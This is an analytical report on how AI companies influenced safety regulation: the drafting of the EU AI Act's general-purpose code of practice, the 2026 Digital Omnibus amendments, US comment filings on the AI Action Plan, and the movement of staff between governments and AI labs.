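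The deal limited the risk duties to a few developers, which made them narrower than in Parliament's version. It was still stronger than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which contained almost nothing on general-purpose models. Campaigners who describe the result as watered down are comparing it with Parliament's version. The deal also made the Act less likely to entrench the largest labs, since smaller developers escaped its most expensive duties.

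### Who had access to the drafters of the code

The Act describes the duties for systemic-risk models in a few paragraphs, and the code turns them into specific steps. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but signing is voluntary. This gave them unusual bargaining power, because the code would have achieved little if few of them had signed. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and that Google cast doubt on its participation.

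The Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, approved nearly 400 organisations to take part in drafting the code. But it invited only model developers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list.

The other participants, about 350 organisations, attended large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered, but they couldn't comment or unmute themselves. Sources told the investigators that the AI Office never circulated minutes of the developers' workshops, despite a commitment to do so. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the code's third draft, where they heard that only minor changes were still possible.

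Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true of the mailing list, but developers had more access. Holding separate technical workshops for them was reasonable, given what they know about testing. Withholding the minutes is harder to justify, since without them nobody else could correct what the developers had said. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* also reports that leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text.

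*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government also pressed the Commission, sending a letter against the code through its mission to the EU. The Trump administration was threatening tariffs over European rules for technology companies, so any concession in spring 2025 may have been a response to the administration as much as to the companies.

### What changed between the drafts

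The change that most clearly matches a company request was to the list of systemic risks. The second draft separated risks that developers had to assess, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, from those they only had to consider. It placed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" on the mandatory list. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for it to be made optional, and the third draft, published in March 2025, did so. Developers would have to assess it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

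This narrowed the code. The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, but it doesn't establish that the drafters acted because of them. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, attributes the change to a narrow reading of the Act, in which a risk is systemic only if a model's most advanced capabilities cause it. Discrimination falls outside that reading because even a fairly weak model can discriminate, and lawyers could have reached this conclusion without the companies' help. CDT rejects the reading, pointing out that the Act itself gives discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of the risks it covers.

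The final code, published on 10 July 2025, reversed part of the change, as civil society groups and members of Parliament had asked. This made it stronger than the third draft. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination did not return to the mandatory list. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said members had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, while developers had "obtained important concessions" (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

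Companies also resisted outside evaluation, though a participant from a nonprofit told the investigators that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". On copyright, the third draft weakened several firm duties to "reasonable efforts", in line with Google's and Microsoft's objections. The final code kept the outside evaluators, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes them as having a key role in the code's risk assessments. A developer can go without an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as a model already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is a possible loophole, although it also deals with a real shortage of evaluators.

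According to its own summary, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped performance indicators and "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead. The indicators would have helped officials measure whether companies were keeping their commitments, so dropping them weakened the code. It isn't publicly known who asked for this. But the final code's reporting duties are stricter than California's in one important respect, because a signatory must report the theft of a model's weights within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

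The drafters therefore conceded most on copyright and discrimination. Duties to address the risks that matter most to frontier safety, such as weapons and loss of control, stayed mandatory. Companies may have cared less about those duties because they already tested for such risks, while a strict copyright rule could have threatened their access to training data.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral signed the code. OpenAI also signed, and its *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) describes the company as the first American developer to do so. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, even though the third draft had moved towards the industry's position. The Act still applies to Meta, which must show in another way that it complies.

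### The 2026 changes to the Act

A week before the Commission published the code, the heads of nearly 50 large European companies asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years, including duties on general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

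The table's summary of the final law comes from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and the companies' requests come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026). A dash means neither source identifies a company or trade association that asked for the change.

| Subject | Change | Who asked | Effect |
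|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | duties start in December 2027, not August 2026 | Meta and trade associations | weakening |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | duties start in August 2028, not August 2027 | Meta and trade associations | weakening |
| Marking AI-generated content | four more months for systems already on sale | — | weakening |
| Safety components | AI that only assists users or improves performance not automatically covered | — | narrowing |
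| AI literacy | employers must support it, not ensure it | — | weakening |
| Sensitive personal data | more companies can use it to find and correct bias | Google and a trade association | weakening |
| Sexual images of people without their consent, and child abuse material | ban on AI systems for making them | — | strengthening |
| AI Office | wider supervisory powers | — | strengthening |

The entry on sensitive data is the most debatable. The change relaxes a privacy protection, but without data on ethnicity a company may be unable to tell whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows the use of such data only where strictly necessary and keeps the existing safeguards. Google had asked to extend the permission to all AI systems and general-purpose models, so the result closely matches its request.

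The official reason for the long delay was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Two trade associations had asked for at least 12 months between the publication of standards and the start of the duties. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) argues that large technology companies dominate the private bodies that write these standards. If so, companies benefited from a delay in standards they were helping to write, but this isn't evidence that they slowed the work down. Without standards to follow, smaller companies would also have struggled to comply on time.

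Parliament and the Council didn't accept everything the industry had won from the Commission. The Commission proposed delaying the marking rules for AI-generated content by six months, Parliament wanted three, and they settled on four, although companies had argued that even six was too short, according to William Fry's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). The Commission had also proposed that companies no longer have to register systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk, as two trade associations had asked. The final law appears to have kept a registration duty, judging by Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

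Nothing in the table clearly entrenches the largest labs. The law also extends some of the relief for small companies, such as simpler documentation and lower penalties, to medium-sized ones. This weakens medium-sized companies' duties but makes those duties easier for a growing rival to bear.

The labs differed in how much they asked for. Meta wanted the EU to pause implementation and enforcement of the whole Act while reforming it. In its blueprint, OpenAI welcomed the easier timelines, which it described as help for "local players". The campaigners' comparison contains no requests from OpenAI or Anthropic. Other companies lobbied through trade associations. According to Euronews (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, for example, complained that the Commission had not raised the "outdated compute threshold" for systemic risk. A higher threshold would have applied the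 frontier duties to fewer models, but White & Case lists no such change in the final law.

Critics disagree about how much the amendments matter. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry thinks the wider deregulation is too slow, while digital rights groups think it goes too far. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The 16-month delay matters to someone whom a biased hiring system rejects in 2027, but most of the duties remain.

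The campaign for a pause failed to delay the rules for frontier models. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as originally planned. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

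## What comment filings show

When a US agency writes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft, accept written comments from anyone and explain what it did with them. The European Commission also consults the public, but in the US, courts enforce the legal duty to consult. Researchers can use the resulting records to compare what companies asked for with what they got, which mostly wasn't possible for the state bills and the EU code.

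### From proposed rule to final rule

The procedure is called notice and comment, and it comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes the main stages. With the court stage added, it works like this:

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule and its reasons.
2. Anyone can send written comments before a deadline. The agency puts them in the docket, usually on the website regulations.gov.
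3. The agency considers the comments and responds to the significant ones. Levin (2025) traces how the Supreme Court came to treat this as a procedural duty under the Act.
4. The agency publishes the final rule with a preamble that discusses the main objections and any changes.
5. Opponents can sue, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. A group that stayed silent during the comment period generally can't raise its objection later.

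Because a detailed comment could become a lawsuit, agencies have a reason to take it seriously and companies have a reason to write it.

A docket contains the commenters' requests, the changes to the text and the agency's reasons for those changes. Private meetings, such as those behind the edits to SB 53, rarely leave a comparable record.

Comment filings have limits as evidence. A filing contains only what a company is willing to ask for in public. Anthropic's confidential draft bill, for example, differed from the framework it had published. Agencies can also skip the comment procedure if they find "good cause", such as when it would be impracticable, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The procedure doesn't cover general statements of policy or White House strategy documents such as the 2025 AI Action Plan.

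### What agencies did with comments on other subjects

The best-known evidence of a business advantage comes from *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), in which Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analysed more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. Only business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose. Earlier studies had found little sign of such an advantage, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026).

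Much of the contact happens before there is a proposal to comment on. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied 90 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic air pollution from industries such as boat building and coke ovens. The researchers chose the EPA partly because it had a reputation for resisting cosy relationships with industry, so an imbalance there would more likely come from the process than from the staff. The agency had also logged many of its early contacts, though the law didn't require it to.

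Law students sorted each logged contact by date and type of group. Before the EPA proposed a rule, industry averaged more than 80 contacts and public interest groups fewer than one. Industry then sent about 80% of the formal comments, and public interest groups about 4%.

Wagner and colleagues also recorded whether the EPA agreed to weaken or strengthen the rule in response to each significant comment. The EPA generally doesn't name industry commenters in its preambles, so the researchers assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry. The EPA weakened rules more often when industry sent more comments, which fits that assumption. But the method counts a minor paperwork change the same as a major exemption, and it relies on the EPA's own account of what it changed.

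In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 to see whether the binding text changed when an agency cited a comment. Tran and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the citations came with no change. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to protect themselves in court while keeping control of the policy. A company cited throughout a rule's preamble may therefore have had very little effect on the rule.

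*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examines individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, instead of whole rules. It covers 36 EPA rulemakings and 70,075 comments from 2010 to 2022. Fan and Yao used software to extract the obligations and match comments to them, and checked samples by hand. Twenty-nine of the rulemakings yielded usable results, with 12,243 proposed obligations.

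The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. The gap could reflect responsiveness to comments, or heavily debated rules may change more throughout. Among obligations in the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily addressed ones, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 2.87 is compatible with no relationship. The EPA revised 62% of the obligations that someone opposed and 68% of those that someone supported, so the side commenters took made no clear difference either.

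Fan and Yao did not measure which requests the EPA granted. If a company asked for a later deadline and the agency moved it earlier, they would still count the obligation as revised. Their comparison of organisations with individuals is even weaker, because they had to guess each commenter's type from the comment's title. Under a stricter rule for guessing, organisations formed the majority on only 4 of 111 heavily addressed obligations, too few to compare.

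Companies get another chance to influence important rules after the comment period, when the White House budget office reviews them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

### Why the studies disagree

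Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Suppose companies send an agency 80 requests and public interest groups send 4, and the agency grants a quarter of each. The final rule then contains 20 changes requested by companies and one requested by public interest groups. A researcher who compares success rates would find no bias, while one who counts changes would find a large bias toward companies.

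According to the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about economically significant rules. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded much less often. A study that counts every edit will therefore find more responsiveness than one that counts only substantive changes.

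The timing of influence may explain more. A company that has settled its main concerns before the proposal will comment on details, which an agency can easily accept. A public interest group that sees the rule for the first time may object to the whole approach. Accepting that objection could force the agency to publish a new proposal and take comments again, as Wagner and colleagues point out. The group's comments would therefore fail more often even if the official reading them had no preference for industry. As with bills, comparing the drafts would miss whatever the company had obtained beforehand.

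The number of comments matters less than campaigners might hope. Prasad reports in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* that the EPA reviewed 1,000 mass comment campaigns on 21 proposed rules from 2012 to 2016, but that they did not produce substantive changes. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former EPA regulators said they valued data and technical recommendations. This favours commenters with specialised knowledge, and regulated companies often have the most.

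The evidence for unequal access is stronger than the evidence for unequal treatment of comments. The EPA revised about half of the obligations that drew little or no comment, so a revision that follows a company's request is weak evidence that the request caused it.

### Who brings evidence to AI dockets

In an early federal consultation on AI accountability, companies and industry groups generally wanted self-regulation or the narrowest possible government rules, according to Imbue, itself an AI company. Nonprofits and academics more often wanted enforceable legal standards. Critics of the labs would expect this pattern, but it doesn't show whether any group got what it asked for.

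Wendy Wagner, who led the air pollution study, had described a subtler risk in 2010 that she called information capture. A company can gain control over a decision by supplying so much technical material that officials struggle to process it and poorer groups can't afford to respond. AI regulation looks vulnerable to this because labs know far more about their models than anyone else.

Tran and colleagues studied comments filed in 40 federal dockets on AI. They started with 13,698 comments and removed short ones, copies from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments.

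Businesses cited about four sources in a comment of average length. The table shows how many sources other groups cited in comments of the same length, relative to businesses.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Trade associations | 1.7 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times |

Compared with businesses, universities cited research articles about eight times as often, and trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often. Companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

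These results count against the idea that businesses overwhelm AI dockets with research. Tran and colleagues note that they are also in some tension with industry's calls for evidence-based policy. But they are only weak evidence against capture more generally.

Citation counts measure how much a filing uses existing sources, but a lab's advantage comes mostly from unpublished facts. An OpenAI engineer's statement about how often a safeguard fails may need no citation and still matter more to an agency than twenty journal articles. Websites were the most common source, but the researchers didn't examine their content, so the category could include both detailed company safety reports and marketing pages.

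The business group also includes many commenters other than frontier developers, so its average is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. And the study leaves out reports that commenters attached to their main submissions, although Wagner was worried about large volumes of technical material. This probably affects the result only slightly, since just 165 submissions had several attachments.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* found that organisations of every kind cited their own work. Just 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and they included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. Where the researchers could identify the authors, 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, against 16% for businesses. The paper suggests at one point that businesses cite their own research most often, but these figures don't support that. When businesses did cite their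 own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. This may partly reflect how quickly companies publish in AI.

The study doesn't measure whether any citation changed a policy. A regulator could ignore a university's thirty references and adopt a lab's unsupported request.

### Three filings on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House science office asked for views on a national AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 responses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google filed in March, and the administration published the plan on 23 July. The companies covered many of the same subjects in their filings but wanted different things.

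| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | relief from them for companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government | no request for preemption | a federal law that overrides state laws on frontier models | steer federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules |
| Advanced chip exports | keep limits on China and make sales to democratic allies easier | tighten the limits | reduce the burden on US cloud companies | enforce limits more strictly and sell more to allies |
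| Training on copyrighted work | protect it | not mentioned | protect it | not mentioned |

The plan did not override any state law, but it gave OpenAI and Google some of what they wanted, since a state might drop a bill to protect its funding. The two companies also made a prominent request on copyright, which the plan did not address.

On safety, OpenAI wanted cooperation with the government to stay voluntary. It offered access and information in exchange for relief from hundreds of state bills, and suggested the Commerce Department could run the arrangement, perhaps by redesigning the AI Safety Institute, a small federal body that tested frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the institute and become much better at testing models for national security risks. It also proposed closer cooperation on protecting labs from spies and thieves. Google opposed broad disclosure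 requirements, which it said could expose trade secrets or help people get around safeguards. It argued that a developer often can't see how customers use its model and shouldn't be responsible for their misuse.

The proposals in OpenAI's and Google's filings would have narrowed or weakened state safety law. Anthropic's proposals would have helped the government find dangerous models while placing few new duties on the company.

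### Following three requests into the plan

Of the requests in the filings, Anthropic's request on testing most closely matches what the government did. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the AI Action Plan in July put the center in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. The evaluations remained voluntary, as OpenAI had wanted.

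But the idea predated both filings. The institute had signed testing agreements with both companies in August 2024. Two months later President Biden's national security memorandum made it the industry's main contact for such tests, and more than 60 companies and advocacy groups asked Congress to make the institute permanent, in a letter organised by ARI and a technology trade association. The labs may still have helped save the institute, because the new administration was cutting agencies and had abandoned much of Biden's AI policy. Nobody has published evidence of what officials would have done without the filings.

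Anthropic also asked for classified channels through which labs and intelligence agencies could share warnings about threats. The plan matched this request more loosely, telling defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to work with leading developers against hackers and disloyal insiders. Biden's memorandum had already told agencies to give developers information about such threats, and security officials have their own reasons to keep American models out of foreign hands.

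In the third request, Anthropic asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. In April 2025, a month after the filing, the administration required a licence for H20 sales to China, which stopped them. In July, about a week before the plan came out, Nvidia announced that the government would let sales resume. The request would have counted as a success in April, but it had failed by the time of the plan, even though the plan called for stricter enforcement of chip controls in general.

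On the day the plan was published, Anthropic wrote that many of its recommendations reflected the company's filing. Many do match the filing, but that doesn't show they came from it. The science office received more than 10,000 responses, so almost any sensible recommendation would match at least one. The office had also asked for ideas without publishing a draft, so there is no earlier text to compare with the plan, and it didn't have to say which comments it accepted.

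Anthropic asked for a national target of 50 gigawatts of additional power for AI by 2027, a request distinctive enough to trace. The plan supported more electricity generation but did not adopt the target. It overlaps with Anthropic's filing mostly on general aims that many others also requested.

### Whose concerns the plan reflected

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the plan with the letters as a whole. It used topic modelling, in which software finds sets of words that tend to appear together, to identify which topics different kinds of commenter discussed. Individuals were strongly concerned about AI's effect on their lives, while the other groups wrote more about developing AI. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

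This fits the view that companies set the agenda, but Anthropic and Google both wrote about chip exports and wanted nearly opposite changes. A plan that discussed exports would resemble both letters, whichever company's request it rejected. The topics the private sector didn't raise could matter as much as its requests, but topic modelling can't show why officials left a topic out.

The Trump administration had chosen the subject before anyone commented. A January 2025 executive order called for a plan to sustain American dominance in AI, a topic that companies are better placed than private citizens to address. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents depended partly on how governments asked for comments. In Australia, 36% of respondents were individuals and 24% were firms.

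Some individuals wrote in response to the labs. Tran and colleagues found near-identical letters from people in the entertainment industry, who accused OpenAI and Google of seeking special exceptions to copyright law. The plan contained no such exceptions. The letters may have helped keep them out, but record companies, publishers and film studios were also lobbying against the exceptions, and the administration could leave the question to the courts.

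### Dockets that don't lead to rules

Tran and colleagues couldn't test the influence of comments because many of the AI dockets they studied have not led to regulation. They had already excluded dockets that produced no government response, so their sample is skewed towards consultations that agencies took seriously. The usual response was a report or guidance, and companies can often ignore guidance without breaking the law.

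The federal government came closest to a binding AI safety rule through notice and comment in September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that developers training models with more than 10^26 operations report regularly on their safety tests and security. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Companies had commented on the draft, but the election explains what happened to it better than their comments do.

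The EPA studies therefore apply to frontier AI only indirectly. They describe agencies with a legal duty to regulate, a published draft and opponents ready to sue, and the Action Plan had none of these. The FRONTIER Act would change this if Commerce used notice and comment to set the minimum standards the bill requires. Labs and their critics would then argue over the same published text, though the air pollution rules suggest that labs would do much of their lobbying before Commerce published it.

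## What the movement of staff between government and industry shows

A comment filing records what a company asked for. When a lab hires a former official, the public usually learns only a name, a date and a job title. The usual term for this movement of people between government posts and the industry that government regulates is the revolving door. It could affect safety rules through three mechanisms, and each predicts something different:

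- Officials may go easy on a company that could hire them. If so, they should treat their eventual employers more leniently than their colleagues do, and most of all when those employers are hiring.
- Former officials may sell access to people they used to work with. In that case, clients should pay them less once those people leave office.
- People may carry expertise and an outlook with them. A former official hired for knowledge should stay valuable after old colleagues have gone. An official who has absorbed the industry's outlook should favour the industry as a whole, even companies that would never offer a job.

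Only the first requires an official to neglect the job while in office. The third can improve a rule or bias it, depending on what the person knows and believes.

### What clients pay former officials for

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tested the second mechanism by comparing the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator before and after that senator left office. When the senator leaves, the lobbyist loses an important contact but still knows as much about policy. Revenue fell by 24%, immediately and lastingly, and it fell further when the senator had been more senior.

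In a column two years earlier, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had put the fall in revenue at 20%, or $177,000 a year, which implies that these lobbyists brought in nearly $900,000 a year on average. So they kept about three-quarters of their revenue after the senator left. Some of that may reflect expertise and some may reflect other contacts.

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) tried to separate lobbyists' connections from their expertise, using records on about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. Because the records don't show whom a lobbyist met, the economists treated a campaign donation as a sign of a connection, and work on a narrow range of issues as a sign of expertise.

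When a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, lobbyists connected to that legislator became more likely to work on defence. Lobbyists selling knowledge of health policy would have stayed with health. But experts were more likely than other lobbyists to have ties to politicians of the opposite party, which suggests that politicians also wanted information. Clients paid more for lobbyists with either connections or expertise, though the premium for connections was more consistent.

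Lobbyists associated with a party also earned more when that party held power. When Congress became busy with a subject, specialists in it earned no more than before, but lobbyists without a background in the subject started working on it. This may have happened in AI since 2023, in which case many of the new AI lobbyists know more about Congress than about AI.

Both studies measure what clients were willing to pay. A client can pay a lot for a meeting that has no effect, so neither study shows that access changed a law.

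### Do officials go easy on future employers?

The strongest evidence that some do comes from the US patent office, where examiners decide whether to grant patents. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) compared examiners who later joined firms that file patent applications with examiners who stayed. According to the patent law firm Boult, the study covered more than 10,000 examiners and a million applications, and about 1,000 examiners left for law firms.

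The patent office assigns applications almost at random, so examiners can't easily pick out the strong ones from a favoured firm. Examiners who later left granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to the firms that hired them, an increase in the approval rate from about 68% to between 76% and 80%. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, but this leniency weakened during recessions, when firms were hiring less. The patents they granted to these firms made broader claims, and later patents cited them less often, which suggests lower quality. General sympathy for applicants wouldn't vary with the job market, so this is good evidence for the first mechanism.

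Studies of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, suggest the opposite. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways that hoping for a private job might affect the agency's trial lawyers. They might go soft to please law firms, or be tough to show off their skill. The study followed 336 lawyers and 284 enforcement actions from 1990 to 2007, The New York Times reported. Overall, lawyers who later moved to industry were not softer. According to Treasury & Risk (2012), an early version of the results showed that those who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC tended to be more aggressive, for example by naming chief executives as defendants.

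The study looked at cases that the SEC brought, so it would miss a case that officials quietly dropped. *Revolving Regulators*, a report by the Project On Government Oversight, says the SEC's inspector general had identified instances in which the revolving door appeared to help companies avoid enforcement. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still called the research on SEC staff "inconclusive".

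The patent office and the SEC may differ because the employers who hire from them want different skills. A patent firm gains when examiners approve its applications. A firm that defends companies against the SEC needs people who know how to build a difficult case, and it has more clients when the SEC is strict. A lab that recruits a government model tester is more like the defense firm, because it wants someone good at finding dangerous capabilities. A lab filling a post in its policy office may care more about whether officials like the candidate.

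Regulators can also adopt the outlook of the people they deal with, even without a job offer. An article in ProMarket argues that SEC lawyers may absorb defence lawyers' scepticism about shareholder lawsuits because they deal with defence lawyers constantly and rarely with the lawyers who bring those lawsuits. Government AI testers are in a similar position because they need the labs' cooperation and have much less contact with people whom a model might harm.

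### From government to the labs

By August 2026, the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that opposes corporate influence on the executive branch, had found 22 former senior Biden administration officials working at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta (*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, 2026).

Most of the people it names had worked on chips, defence or diplomacy. Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, now at OpenAI, came from the Commerce Department office that subsidises chip factories. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, who set up an AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security, leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. These hires may do more to help the companies win contracts than to help them change safety law. *AI labs hire from US intelligence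 to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that labs have also recruited from US intelligence agencies to protect themselves against foreign spies. A count of former officials, like a lobbying total, therefore overstates the effort that went into safety rules.

The moves in the next table come closer to that subject, or involve people who now hold senior policy or governance roles.

| Person | Public role | Company role | Work on AI safety rules while in the public role |
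|---|---|---|---|
| Cédric O | French digital minister until 2022 | Mistral AI, 2023 | not on the duties for general-purpose models that he later lobbied about |
| Elizabeth Kelly | director of the US AI Safety Institute from February 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 | ran voluntary testing |
| Tarun Chhabra | technology coordinator at the National Security Council under Biden | Anthropic, 2025 | national security policy on AI |
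| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister until July 2024 | adviser to Anthropic, October 2025 | set up the UK AI Safety Institute |
| Chris Liddell | deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic's board, February 2026 | none on frontier models |
| Dean Ball | White House AI adviser in 2025 | OpenAI, July 2026 | a main author of the AI Action Plan |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | co-leader of California's expert group on frontier AI | Anthropic trustee, January 2026; head of global affairs, August 2026 | advice that shaped SB 53 |
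| Jessica Schumer | chief of staff of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers | OpenAI's policy work in the US Northeast, September 2026 | none |

Cuéllar's move has the closest connection to a safety law, because he and two other academics led the California group whose advice shaped SB 53. Seven months after the group reported, Anthropic (2026) announced that he was joining its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its public mission. According to Anthropic's announcement, he left the trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) notes that he reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

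The group's recommendations are weak evidence that Cuéllar did a favour for a future employer. The group recommended transparency, which Anthropic also wanted. But it also recommended third-party assessment, which went further than the law that Anthropic endorsed, and it warned against thresholds based on company size, which Anthropic had praised. Access to Governor Newsom doesn't explain the appointment well either, because Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Cuéllar's expertise and reputation are a better explanation, since he had been a judge on California's highest court and had run a research institute with scholars in 20 countries.

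Kelly's case looks more like the patent examiners', because the institute she ran tested the models of the company that later hired her. It evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the UK, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The Daily Beast lists her among the Biden officials who moved to Anthropic. But the institute could not impose duties on anyone, and it had testing agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Showing favouritism would require evidence that the institute tested Anthropic's models less thoroughly or reported the results more favourably, and nobody has published any.

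Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* that Ball joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a team that studies frontier risks, jobs and the relationship between labs and governments. The AI Action Plan he helped write kept model testing voluntary and discouraged burdensome state laws, both of which suited OpenAI. But he had published his case against a central AI regulator in 2025. OpenAI may have hired him for views he already held, in which case the plan would have looked the same without the prospect of a job there.

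Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that OpenAI's three new state policy hires had a mix of Republican ties, Democratic ties and industry experience. One of them is the daughter of Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate. She had no previous role in AI safety rules, but her new territory covers the Northeast, where New York has a safety law and Massachusetts has been considering one.

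The labs' hiring has followed the change of government, as the access mechanism predicts, since an election changes the value of an official's contacts but not their technical knowledge. According to Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*, Anthropic's early recruits from the Biden administration annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI, and in June 2025 the company was close to choosing a Republican for its top government relations job. In February 2026, Liddell, who had overseen technology and regulatory initiatives in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*, 2026). By October 2026, Anthropic had appointed at least two former Trump officials that year and OpenAI at least three, according to Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026).

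### From the labs into government

The American and British testing institutes both recruited from the labs. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named Paul Christiano, who had run alignment research at OpenAI, as the US institute's head of AI safety. He gave up a seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to take the job. In Britain, Jade Leung moved from OpenAI to become the institute's chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to lead its research. All three worked on testing models, which can inform safety rules, but neither institute can make them.

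The AI safety institutes could hardly have done without former lab staff, since few other people had tested a frontier model, but these recruits brought their outlook with them. Critics who think the labs steer governments' attention towards the risks of biological weapons and loss of control, and away from police surveillance or discrimination, can cite these appointments as evidence. That evidence is ambiguous because the British government had already decided to focus on extreme risks when it set up its institute, and chose staff who could study them.

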